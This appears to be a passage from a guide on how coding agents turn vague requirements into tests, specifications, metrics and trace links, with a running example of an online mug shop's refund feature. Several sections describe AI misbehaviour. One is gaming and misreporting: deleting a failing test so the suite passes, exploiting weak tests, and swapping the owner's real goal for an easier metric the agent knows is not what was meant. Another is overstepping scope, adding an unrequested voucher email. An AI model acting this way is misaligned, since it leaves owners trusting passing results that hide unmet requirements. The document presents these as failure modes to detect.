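TiCoder would show the second test first. The owner says yes, which removes six programs. The last two tests now tie at 0.33. If TiCoder shows the one about 40 days, the owner says no, and the three programs with the 14-day rule remain. All three would refund a printed custom mug, which the owner does not want. Because they all give the same result, the test that would expose the mistake now scores 0 and drops to the bottom of the list, where the owner might never see it. TiCoder, like ClarifyGPT, can miss a mistake that all its programs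 share.

The score also leaves out programs that crash. In one benchmark task, the top-ranked test covered how a function should handle an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The correct answer was "undefined", so asking about this case eliminated none of the programs.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, found that it took an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions, depending on the benchmark, to reach a test that matched the intended behaviour. In the later study, GPT-4-turbo's first-choice program was right on 69.8% of problems before the user answered any questions. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, that share rose to 80.7% after one answer, but only to 83.1% after five.

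### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on people. Of the 15 participants, six were from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs, four of them faulty. The second asked the participant to judge two tests and then showed only the programs that fitted the answers. The third asked for the correct output of each test. The participant then had to identify the correct program, if there was one.

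| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, while the rise to 64% was not. The differences in time were not significant either, so judging the tests did not noticeably slow people down.

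The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 15 attempts per assistant, and the conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose the tests in advance so that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, which a generated test may not do in ordinary work. Participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. The tasks came from a benchmark of small exercises for entry-level programmers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty code. A change to the shop's software could involve a database, a payment provider and several files, which would make a test slower to run and harder to understand.

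One task shows why it matters whether people judge an answer or produce it. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that some people might also have accepted the test if it had wrongly given the answer as 3.

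If a user answers incorrectly, TiCoder removes every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a test. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) proposes comparing two approaches, asking users a few targeted questions and having them approve every test, to see how many interruptions are worth the errors they prevent.

### Soundness and completeness

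A specification can itself be wrong. It is *sound* if it accepts the behaviour that the user would accept, and *complete* if it rejects the behaviour that the user would reject. Only the user can say for certain which behaviour is correct, but a set of tests can stand in for the user.

Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calls a specification S correct, or sound, with respect to T if

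S accepts (i, o) for every test in T

To measure completeness, he keeps the inputs and changes the outputs, so that each test produces several wrong pairs (i, o′). Then

completeness = number of altered pairs that S rejects / number of altered pairs

Neither calculation requires the program, so an agent can check a specification before it writes any code. The method requires up to five altered outputs for each test. To make them, the tool flips true to false, adds or subtracts a random number from an integer, or drops or inserts a list element.

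One of the specifications he checked was for a Dafny function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 had written it, and the researchers who reviewed it had labelled it "strong". Its first line was:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x)
```

This means that every element of the result appears in both arrays. A second line says that the result contains no repeats. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5], and the specification accepts it. It rejects [6], which appears in only one array. But it also accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, and its completeness was 0.6. Lahiri points out in his later article that it even accepts an empty list, which has no wrong elements and no repeats. The specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Changing the one-way arrow to a two-way arrow, `<==>`,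 adds that requirement.

The reviewers had missed similar gaps in other specifications. A specification for finding the largest difference between two numbers in a list required only that no difference exceed the result, so an answer of one million would usually pass. The soundness check also caught a familiar misreading. One task asked to remove every number that appeared more than once, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each.

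The tests used in place of the user can also be wrong. Some correct specifications failed the soundness check because the researchers made copying errors when preparing the tests, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25. The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores matched the human labels with a few exceptions. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a related check, in which Dafny's verifier compares test cases with the specification before the program runs. It reports that this check is effective at finding incomplete postconditions.

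### A refund rule that allows no refund

The shop's postcondition, "the refund is at most the amount paid," has the same kind of gap as the Dafny specification. If a customer paid $20 for a plain mug that arrived five days ago, the correct refund is $20. Ten altered outputs might be $0, $5, $10, $19.99, $20.01, $21, $25, $40, $200 and $2,000. The postcondition rejects the six above $20 but accepts the four below it, including $0, so its completeness is 6/10, or 0.6.

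The obvious fix is to require the refund to equal the amount paid. This rejects all ten wrong amounts but fails a second test, in which a mug arrived 40 days ago and the correct refund is $0.

| Specification | Accepts both correct refunds? | Completeness on the first order |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is at most the amount paid | Yes | 0.6 |
| The refund equals the amount paid | No | 1.0 |
| The refund equals the amount paid if the customer may cancel, and otherwise is zero | Yes | 1.0 |

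The third version is the best, but it depends on a separate rule for when a customer may cancel. If that rule counts the 14 days from dispatch, the specification will reject refunds the shop owes.

The completeness score also depends on which wrong outputs the agent tries. The first specification would score 1.0 if it were tested with ten amounts above $20, and 0 if all ten were below $20. Lahiri therefore argues that the altered outputs should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems. In the shop, a likely mistake is to leave out the delivery charge. The refund would then be too small, but the first specification would accept it. The score also gives a missing cent the same weight as a missing $20.

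A specification can also be incomplete even when the score is 1.0. The tests in this example involve only the customer who placed the order, so they cannot show whether someone else could cancel it.

### Turning "quick" into a number

The agent has to turn "refunds should be quick" into a metric because speed is a matter of degree, whereas a refund amount is either right or wrong. Functional tests won't show whether refunds are quick enough. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) makes the general point that functional results cannot establish whether software meets its quality requirements.

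Written requirements often include a number but are still vague. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Light over Heavy*, examined 212 performance requirements, mostly from academic software projects. Only 16.5% lacked a number, but all 212 were imprecise in some way. Many did not specify how far a result could fall short of the target and still be tolerable, or whether beating it had any value.

Small differences in wording can change how a requirement is interpreted. Wang and Chen interpret "no longer than 15 seconds" as a firm limit, where faster results may be better still. They interpret "in 15 seconds" as a target with some tolerance, where all faster results are equally good. They express such readings as a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. For "respond in 2 seconds", the score is 1 up to 2 seconds, then falls steadily to 0 at 10 seconds if the system times out at that point. A response after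 6 seconds would score 0.5.

Their pattern-matching program sorted requirements into such types with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for three language models. Those models were fairly small, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. In any case, a shop owner who writes "in three days" may not have chosen the words so carefully, so it is safer to ask what they meant.

For a metric, the agent and the owner have to agree on at least four things:

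| What to settle | Choice for the shop | What a different choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time from the cancellation until the money reaches the customer's bank | Stopping the clock when the shop sends the money would hide delays at the bank |
| Population | Every refund the shop owes | Counting only refunds that have arrived would leave out those that never do |
| Threshold | 95% within three days | With 200 refunds, 99% would allow two late ones instead of ten |
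| Time window | Each calendar month | A yearly figure could hide a bad December |

The result is "each month, 95% of refunds reach the customer's bank within three days." This is much clearer than "quick", and the shop could calculate it if its payment provider reports when the money arrives. But it does not limit how late the slowest 5% can be, or show whether the same customers, such as those with foreign banks, are always among them. A refund of the wrong amount also counts as a success if it arrives on time.

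The owner can find some of these gaps by judging borderline cases. Suppose the shop makes 200 refunds a month:

| Month | Within three days | The other refunds | Meets the metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 190 | 10 arrive after six weeks | Yes, at 95% |
| April | 188 | 12 arrive on the fourth day | No, at 94% |

Most owners would prefer April. The metric accepts a bad month and rejects a good one, so it is neither sound nor complete as a specification of "quick". If the owner lowered the share to 90% and also required every refund to arrive within ten days, April would pass and March would fail.

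Models can also suggest quality requirements that nobody has mentioned. In *Automated Non-Functional Requirements Generation in Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Almonte (2025) had models read 34 functional requirements and propose related ones for qualities such as security and reliability. Ten experienced evaluators checked a sample, and 80.4% of the qualities the models had assigned matched their choices. But the models produced 1,593 proposals, or about 47 for each original requirement. That is too many for a shop owner to read about a cancel button, so the agent would have to select the few that could change what it builds.

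### Deriving metrics from user feedback

Researchers have tried to infer metrics from users' reactions instead of asking users to define them. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of the task and typically fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes criteria, and the system can add suitable ones from a collection of 48 existing metrics. It then scores the rated examples on each criterion and uses regression to find the combination that best predicts the users' reactions. By default, it keeps five criteria and reports the weight of each.

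The researchers measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table compares AutoMetrics with a model that judged the work directly from the instructions given to the human raters.

| What people judged | GPT-4o-mini as judge | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-3-32B as judge | AutoMetrics with Qwen-3-32B |
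|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Travel plans | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Code edits | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

AutoMetrics usually did better, but it agreed only weakly with people on code. The feedback for code was whether a programmer had accepted or rejected a suggested edit, which may depend on things the edit does not show, such as what the programmer planned to do next. The models are also old. On travel plans, with only 37 examples to learn from, changing the model moved the result from no agreement to the second-best in the table.

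With so little feedback, a criterion can match people's reactions by chance. For example, if the shop's owner happened to like three cancellation pages with green buttons, the system might make green buttons a criterion for a good cancellation page. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend that people who know the field remove spurious criteria.

Written comments contain more information than a thumbs up. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin et al., 2025) splits comments on agents' work into separate points, links each point to what the agent did and groups similar points into metrics. It scores a set of metrics on *coverage*, the share of users' points that the metrics match, and *redundancy*, the share of the metrics' findings that no user mentioned. The best coverage ranged from 60% for agents in social conversations to 88% for agents that use websites.

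Minimizing redundancy could be a mistake for requirements, because people rarely mention what they take for granted. A metric for customers' privacy, for example, might look redundant until something went wrong.

Criteria for judging work can also come from reviewers' comments on particular passages. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turned such comments into lists of criteria, called rubrics. A model then used each rubric to predict what reviewers would say about new work. On average, its predictions scored 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 with the refined version. The reviewed work consisted of texts such as research proposals and essays, and another model scored the predictions, so the result is only suggestive for comments on code.

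### Rubrics for coding agents

Rubrics are useful for coding work that tests cannot fully judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that a well-designed rubric made human graders of web pages agree more often and made them less likely to prefer pages that looked impressive but did not work.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) bases a rubric for coding agents on the reasons people gave for preferring one result to another. Experts settled on 11 criteria in three groups: accuracy (50% of the weight), code quality (35%) and user experience (15%). A language model's first scores did not agree well enough with human scores, so the researchers refined its instructions over several rounds. When agents revised their work using feedback from the rubric, their scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points on 129 real tasks. Because the improvement was measured with the same rubric,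 it does not by itself show that the original users would have been happier.

Adding up weighted scores also lets strengths make up for failures. Under these weights, a clean and attractive cancellation page that never sent any money could score 50%, with no points for accuracy and full points for everything else. A requirement that the software must meet is better checked with a separate pass-or-fail test.

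An agent can also write a rubric without feedback. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the request and the repository before anyone changes the code. It then writes yes-or-no criteria and weights each from 1 to 3. Another model reads the proposed change without running it and marks which criteria it meets. The score is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

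On 400 tasks from a standard benchmark, about 83% of the time, a change that passed the tests outscored one that failed them. A rubric typically cost 25 cents, and each use of it half a cent. But no user sets the criteria, so the agent's misreading of a request can also end up in the rubric. Gerek and colleagues warn that a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the task is complete, and that agreement with tests does not establish that a change meets its requirements.

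*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways a rubric can pass bad work. It may omit an essential criterion, or it may include one worded too loosely to exclude a wrong answer. For the shop, "sends a refund" would be too loose because a one-cent refund would satisfy it.

### When the number replaces the requirement

The main error an agent can introduce when turning requirements into tests and metrics is to replace a requirement with something easier to measure. The user then approves the replacement because it is precise.

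Suppose the shop's payment provider does not report when money reaches a customer's bank. The agent can measure how long the refund function takes to run, so it proposes "99% of refund requests complete within 500 milliseconds." The owner, who asked for quick refunds, agrees because half a second is quick and the statement looks more professional than anything they would have written. The software can then meet the target every month while customers wait ten days for their money.

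This differs from an ordinary misunderstanding because the agent may know what the owner meant. It chose the number because the code could produce it. As with a leading question, the approval makes the mistake harder to find, and later tests will check the 500 milliseconds. An agent that works to improve the number may also do so in ways that help no customer, much as agents can exploit weak tests.

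Precision is poor evidence that a metric is the right one. "Within 500 milliseconds" leaves less room for interpretation than "quick", but it specifies something the owner never asked about. The owner may also feel less able to object to a technical number than to a sentence about customers.

The agent can make the substitution visible by keeping the original request beside the metric and stating what the metric does not measure. It can also show the owner a case that meets the metric but may not meet the request: "A customer cancels on Monday. Our system handles the request in half a second, and the money reaches her bank ten days later. Should this count as a quick refund?" If the owner says no, the agent needs a different measure, such as arrival dates from the payment provider or a sample of refunds checked with customers. If neither is possible, it can keep the 500-millisecond figure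 as a measure of the software's speed and report that nobody is measuring how soon customers get their money.

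## Linking each requirement to its tests and code

Suppose the agent has built the cancellation feature and every test passes. The owner may still want to know whether each agreed rule has a test and whether the agent added anything they never asked for. They can't work out either from the test results unless somebody has recorded which rule each test and each piece of code is for.

Software engineers call this traceability, which *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) defines as the ability to follow a requirement's life both forward and backward. It starts with giving each requirement an identifier, such as CAN-1, that stays the same when the wording changes. Forward links run from a requirement to its tests and code, so a requirement without them may be a missing or untested feature. Backward links run from code to the requirement behind it, so code without one may be a feature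 nobody asked for.

### A trace table for order cancellation

For the shop, the agent might produce this table:

| ID | Requirement | Tests | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-1 | Customers can cancel ordinary stock until 14 days after delivery | Mug delivered 5 days ago; mug delivered 40 days ago | `can_cancel` |
| CAN-2 | Customers can cancel a custom mug until the workshop prints it | Unprinted mug; printed mug | `can_cancel` |
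| CAN-3 | The refund goes to the card the customer paid with | Refund to card | `send_refund` |
| CAN-4 | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | Double click on "cancel" | `send_refund` |
| CAN-5 | Only the customer who placed an order can cancel it | None | `cancel_page` |
| None | None | None | `email_voucher` |

Requirement coverage is the share of requirements with at least one linked test, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The untested requirement is about privacy, so it deserves attention before a third test for CAN-1 does.

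The function in the last row emails a discount voucher to everyone who cancels. The owner never requested it, and it would cost the shop money. Some code without a requirement is harmless, such as a function that formats dates for the whole site. A missing backward link is therefore a reason to ask about the code, but not necessarily to delete it.

Coverage measures only the requirements in the list. If the agent had never written down CAN-5, the other four requirements would all have tests and coverage would be 100%. A requirement also counts as covered no matter how weak its test is, even if the test would pass with a refund of $0.

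### When the owner changes a rule

Suppose the owner extends the cancellation period from 14 to 30 days. CAN-1 keeps its identifier, but its old links no longer show that the tests and code match the new rule. The agent should mark those links for rechecking and leave them out of the coverage figure until somebody has confirmed them.

| Stage | CAN-1 | Linked tests | Linked code | Confirmed coverage |
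|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14 days | 5 and 40 days | `can_cancel` | 80% |
| Just after the change | 30 days | 5 and 40 days, to recheck | `can_cancel`, to recheck | 60% |
| After the update | 30 days | 5, 20 and 40 days | `can_cancel`, revised | 80% |

Without that mark, the old code would appear correct, because both old tests pass on it. A mug delivered 5 days ago gets a refund under both the old and new rules, and one delivered 40 days ago gets none under either. Only the new test, with a mug delivered 20 days ago, has a different expected result under each rule. The table also shows that `can_cancel` serves CAN-2, so the agent should rerun the tests for custom mugs after editing `can_cancel`.

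*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) describes a system that finds such cases automatically by comparing when a requirement and its linked code last changed. In one example, a requirement about sensor readings changed on 18 February but its code had not changed since 29 January, so the system flags the pair for review. It also flags code that has changed when its requirement has not. The dates don't show whether a later edit dealt with the new rule or only fixed a typo, so a person or another tool still has to check.

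### Writing links during generation

An agent can link code to a requirement as it writes the code, while the requirement is still in its context. The simplest link is a comment with the requirement's identifier, such as "CAN-3", beside the refund function. But a comment has no effect on the program, so a misspelled identifier or a link to a deleted requirement can go unnoticed.

ReqToCode makes the link part of the program by turning each requirement into a named element of the programming language, which developers or agents refer to in the code and tests. If they refer to a name that does not exist, the program will not compile. When somebody retires a requirement, the compiler warns wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the system deletes the element, and any remaining references stop the program from compiling. Schlathölter acknowledges that this guarantees "structural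 presence, not semantic correctness", so code can refer to the refund rule without following it. The system also can't detect code that should have a link but doesn't.

In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) tested whether citations in comments can expose unrequested code. The models had to cite a requirement on every non-trivial line. A program then listed the cited requirement identifiers that did not appear in the specification. These identifiers, called orphans, pointed to code with no real requirement behind it.

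Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for 20 Python tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50, with three separate sessions for each task and method. Panda planted extras in some of the programs, such as functions outside the specification and unauthorised imports. The programs with extras passed all the functional tests, but the orphan check found 86.4% of the extras in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's. It raised no false alarms in 210 checks of programs without planted extras.

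These detection rates probably overstate how well the check would work in practice, because the planted code was supposed to cite invented identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1. The misses were mostly extras with no citation. An agent that adds a voucher email on its own might omit the citation or cite a real requirement such as CAN-3, and the check would miss the email in either case. Panda suggests also flagging lines without citations, which would catch the email if its citation were missing but not if it cited a real requirement. The methods that put no citations in the code scored 0% only because there were no citations to check.

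Citations also made the models' output less consistent. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, programs that Claude wrote for the same task in separate sessions averaged 0.535 with citations and 0.745 without. For GLM, the averages were 0.510 and 0.644. Panda attributes the difference to the many places a citation could go. However, comments were removed before the comparison, so the code itself must have varied more. All the programs passed their tests.

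### Using missing links to guide the agent

Links can also help an agent while it is still building the software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, divide the work among five agents:

1. A refiner rewrites the requirements in a standard form, for example by adding who performs each step.
2. A designer draws diagrams of the program's parts and how they interact.
3. A developer writes the code from the diagrams.
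4. A tester writes and runs tests, and sends failures back to the developer.
5. A validator links requirements to the design and the design to the code, and reports missing links to the designer or developer.

The validator uses a language model to match requirements with parts of the design, because the two may use different words. It then parses the code to check that the classes and functions in the design exist. The agents get up to three rounds to repair missing links.

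The researchers tried TraceDev on 125 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a system) from a tourism project and an education project. A language model wrote test cases from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept those that the original code passed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's code passed 53.63% of the test cases for the tourism project and 56.82% for the education project. Code from two older multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, passed between 12.89% and 24.74%.

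The researchers removed the agents one at a time to see what each contributed, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tourism project. Without the validator, the share of test cases whose behaviour a language model judged the code to implement fell from 54.78% to 39.91%. Without the tester, the share of test cases the code passed fell from 47.19% to 13.9%. Following up missing links therefore seems to help an agent notice features it has left out, but the agent still has to run the code to find out whether the features work.

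TraceDev's links do not include tests, so the system could not produce the shop's table or coverage figure. Its links can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that an incorrect link may lead to unnecessary changes. An incorrect link could also hide a missing feature. For example, if the validator linked the privacy rule to an unrelated login page, it would not report a gap.

### Recovering links afterwards

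Most existing code has no recorded links, so somebody has to reconstruct them. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with GPT-5 on three Java projects, which had 116 to 226 code files each and existing lists of correct links.

The retrieval method picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to a requirement and asks the model about each one. This saves work, but the model can't find files outside those 20. The single agent reads the requirement together with all the code. In one multi-agent version, a critic looks for wrong links in the single agent's list and another agent revises it. In the other version, one agent argues that files belong to the requirement, another argues that they don't, and a third decides.

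The researchers also varied the instructions. The cautious prompt asked only for links and reasons, while the broad prompt told the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones. The table gives precision (the share of proposed links that are right), recall (the share of true links found) and F2, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight because missed links are harder to find later than wrong links are to reject. The last column shows the share of all possible pairs of requirement and file that a person would have to check. All figures are averages over the three projects.

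| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 2.7% |
| Single agent, cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% | 3.1% |
| Single agent, broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| Single agent with critic, broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| Debate, cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 4.5% |
| Debate, broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 8.0% |

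Debate had the best F2 scores, but the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the number of agents. Banerjee and colleagues prefer debate with the broad prompt because it finds more true links. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on the project. On iTrust, a healthcare system, the broad prompt gave people 619 more links to check than the cautious one and found only 14 more true links. On Dronology, which controls drones, the broad prompt gave people 362 more links to check, of which 57 were true.

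All the methods struggled when the code and the requirement used different words. One iTrust requirement was about viewing a lab procedure with the patient's name, but the file that looks up the name never mentions lab procedures. Requirements that affect the whole system were also hard to link to code. With the cautious prompt, the single agent found only 2 of the 76 files linked to a rule about drone coordinates. The shop's privacy rule could be hard to link too if the code that enforces it is in a general login module that never mentions cancellation.

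With the broad prompt, roughly three quarters or more of the proposed links were wrong, so recovered links need checking before anyone uses them in a coverage figure. For new code, having the agent record links as it works makes more sense. Schlathölter suggests using a language model afterwards to look for missing links and check doubtful ones, which is easier than searching the whole codebase from scratch.

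### Which parts of a prompt the tests cover

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) estimates links between a request and its tests without looking at the code. Its motivating example is a booking system that should handle cancellations, refunds and email notifications. Tests could run every line of the code and still check only booking and cancellation.

The method works as follows:

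1. A program splits the prompt into sentences that each state a requirement.
2. A language model reads the prompt and one test, and predicts whether the test follows from the prompt. Its *surprise* is −log *P*(yes), which is low when it considers "yes" likely.
3. The program changes the model's internal attention weights so that one sentence has more influence, and measures the surprise again.
4. If emphasising the sentence lowers the surprise by enough, the program counts that sentence as covered by the test.

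In symbols, test T covers sentence R when

surprise(T, with R emphasised) − surprise(T) < τ

where τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below, which the researchers tuned on a few examples. Prompt coverage is the number of covered sentences divided by the total.

One example prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Two ordinary tests cover the prompt's first two sentences. The third sentence, which gives the −1 rule, needs a test where n is greater than m, such as n = 7 and m = 5. If a program lacks the −1 rule, the two ordinary tests can run every line and still pass, because the program has no code for that rule. Prompt coverage would show that the third sentence has no test.

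The researchers measured how well prompt coverage predicts whether tests find faults, using two collections of short Python problems. For sets of three tests on HumanEval+, the easier collection, an increase in prompt coverage from 0 to 100% was associated with a 39-percentage-point increase in the chance of finding a fault when Qwen2.5-Coder measured coverage, and a 15-point increase when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench, the increases were only 7 and 9 points. The relationship weakened as the number of tests grew, so high prompt coverage is useful for judging a small set of tests but of little use for judging a large one.

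It was more useful for deciding what to test next. The researchers took faulty programs that had passed the existing tests and asked GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests. In one condition, they marked the sentences of the prompt that had no test. In the other, they showed the model the faulty code and marked the lines that no test had run.

| Problems | Faults found, guided by the prompt | Faults found, guided by the code |
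|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faulty programs) | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faulty programs) | 57.4% | 23.5% |

Part of the difference is probably because the model was shown faulty code and may have treated its wrong behaviour as correct. On HumanEval+, the code-guided tests included an input that could have exposed the fault for 61.4% of the programs, but often with the wrong expected answer. The prompt-guided tests included such an input for 92.0% of the programs and still found only about half the faults, so a test can cover the right sentence but expect the wrong result.

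The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models, and the researchers tried it only on short problems. It also can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the prompt, such as the shop's privacy rule.

### Breaking the code to check a link

A link records only a claim that a test is relevant to a requirement, whether an agent writes the link or a tool recovers it. For example, the test linked to CAN-3 might check only that the page displays "Refund sent". The table would look the same, and coverage would still be 80%.

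One way to check the claim is to break the code on purpose, which programmers call mutation testing. For CAN-3, the agent could do the following:

1. Run the linked test and confirm that it passes.
2. In a separate copy of the project, change `send_refund` so that it issues store credit and sends nothing to the card.
3. Run the test again. It should now fail because the card received no money.
4. Discard the broken copy.

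If the test still passes, it does not check where the money goes. The agent could fix this by making the test check what a simulated payment provider received.

The kind of break introduced into the code affects which weak tests it exposes. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, removed the whole body of one function at a time. In every project they studied, they found functions that the tests ran but whose removal made no test fail. Removing a whole function body exposes very weak tests, but it is too coarse for checking a single requirement. For example, a test that only counts refunds would fail if `send_refund` did nothing, but pass if the function sent the money to the wrong place.

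Coding agents write weak tests of this kind too. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 tested an email-processing function using messages the program had already seen. For those messages, the function correctly returns 0 and leaves the mailbox unchanged. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the function's body with code that only returned 0. A test with unread messages would have failed after this change, because the working function marks them as read.

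A sound test may still pass after the code is deliberately changed. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that these "equivalent mutants" can make the result ambiguous. If `cancel_page` and `can_cancel` both checked who placed the order, removing one check would still leave customers protected, and a good privacy test would correctly pass. The link may also point to the wrong code. The agent therefore has to find out why the test passed before rewriting it.

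If a test fails after the code is deliberately broken, the failure shows that the test detects the change, but not that its expected answer is right. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, found that mutation scores were informative when the original code was correct. They consider mutation testing inapplicable when the code may already contain the bug that the tests should find. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original code, so it leaves out any test that fails because of a bug already there.

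Suppose the agent misread CAN-1 and counted the cancellation period from dispatch in both the code and its test. The test would pass with this code and fail if someone removed the time limit, so the link would pass the check even though customers had fewer days to cancel than they should.

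## When the tests pass and the requirement is not met

Tests can pass on software that breaks the user's rules for three different reasons. In a shared misreading, the agent misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the tests from that misunderstanding. Weak tests never try the case where the code goes wrong, or don't look at the result that matters. In test gaming, the agent makes the tests pass by altering them or by writing code that treats their inputs as special cases. In the shop, each of these would produce the same report of passing tests:

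| Cause | What the agent did | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misreading | Counted the 14 days from dispatch in both the code and the tests | Only seven days to cancel if the parcel took a week to arrive |
| Weak test | Issued store credit by mistake, and tested only that the page displays "Refund sent" | No money on their card |
| Test gaming | Deleted the test for double clicks because it kept failing | Two refunds if they click twice |

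Misreading a requirement differs from making an ordinary coding error. Agents in SWE-Clar sometimes explained a requirement correctly but then coded it wrongly, and a test based on the correct explanation can still catch that error.

### Two checks that fail together

Teams often have a person review the code in addition to running tests, hoping each check will catch what the other misses. Suppose the tests miss 20% of coding errors and the reviewer misses 30%. If they miss errors independently, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of errors get past both.

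Now suppose the specification itself is wrong and gives customers "14 days after dispatch." The tests follow the specification, and a reviewer who compares the code with the same document finds that they agree. Both can miss this error every time, however careful the reviewer is. If s is the share of all errors that are already in the specification, the share that gets past both checks is

s + (1 − s) × 0.06

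| Errors already in the specification | Errors that get through | The same, if the tests miss only 10% of coding errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 30% | 34.2% | 32.1% |

Better tests help less as s grows. The 6% may also be optimistic for ordinary coding errors, since cases that are hard to test are often hard to review.

### Tests written after the code

An agent that writes its tests after its code can also copy mistakes from the code into its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three collections of Python problems. They kept the programs that ran but gave some wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task chose the program with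 the least obvious fault. The same model then wrote tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

Tests that the model wrote in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests that it wrote in a new conversation, given only the task description, detected 25%. Adding the faulty code to the new conversation lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Then removing the description made little further difference, which suggests that models given the code relied mainly on it to determine what the program should do. Prompts to reason step by step or to verify the tests did not solve the problem.

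Neither the number of tests nor their coverage showed that the tests would miss faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to verify its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. In nearly every condition, the tests ran more than 90% of the code's lines. In many cases, tests based on the description reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, so their advantage probably came from having the right expected answers.

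The experiment shows the effect of copying from code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of misreading the task, because the same model wrote the program and the tests in every condition. Even the tests based on the description missed three quarters of the faults, perhaps partly because the model misread the task the same way both times. The researchers also chose faults that were hard to detect, so neither percentage is a good estimate for everyday work.

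### Tests too weak to notice a fault

People write weak tests too. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real GitHub issues from Python projects and grades their changes with the projects' own tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two efforts to strengthen those tests. One found 345 changes that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as passing. The other looked for wrong changes that passed and kept new tests that rejected them. These tests rejected 19.71% of the changes that had passed, which lowered the top score from 78.80% to 62.20%.

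It can be hard to tell whether a stricter test is fair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong changes that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. The researchers added tests that rejected 264 of them. They kept a new test only if it accepted every passing change they had not found to be wrong. They could not add any tests for 81 tasks, usually because the developers' own solution was the only good one available. A test that accepts a single solution may be checking how that solution works instead of what it does.

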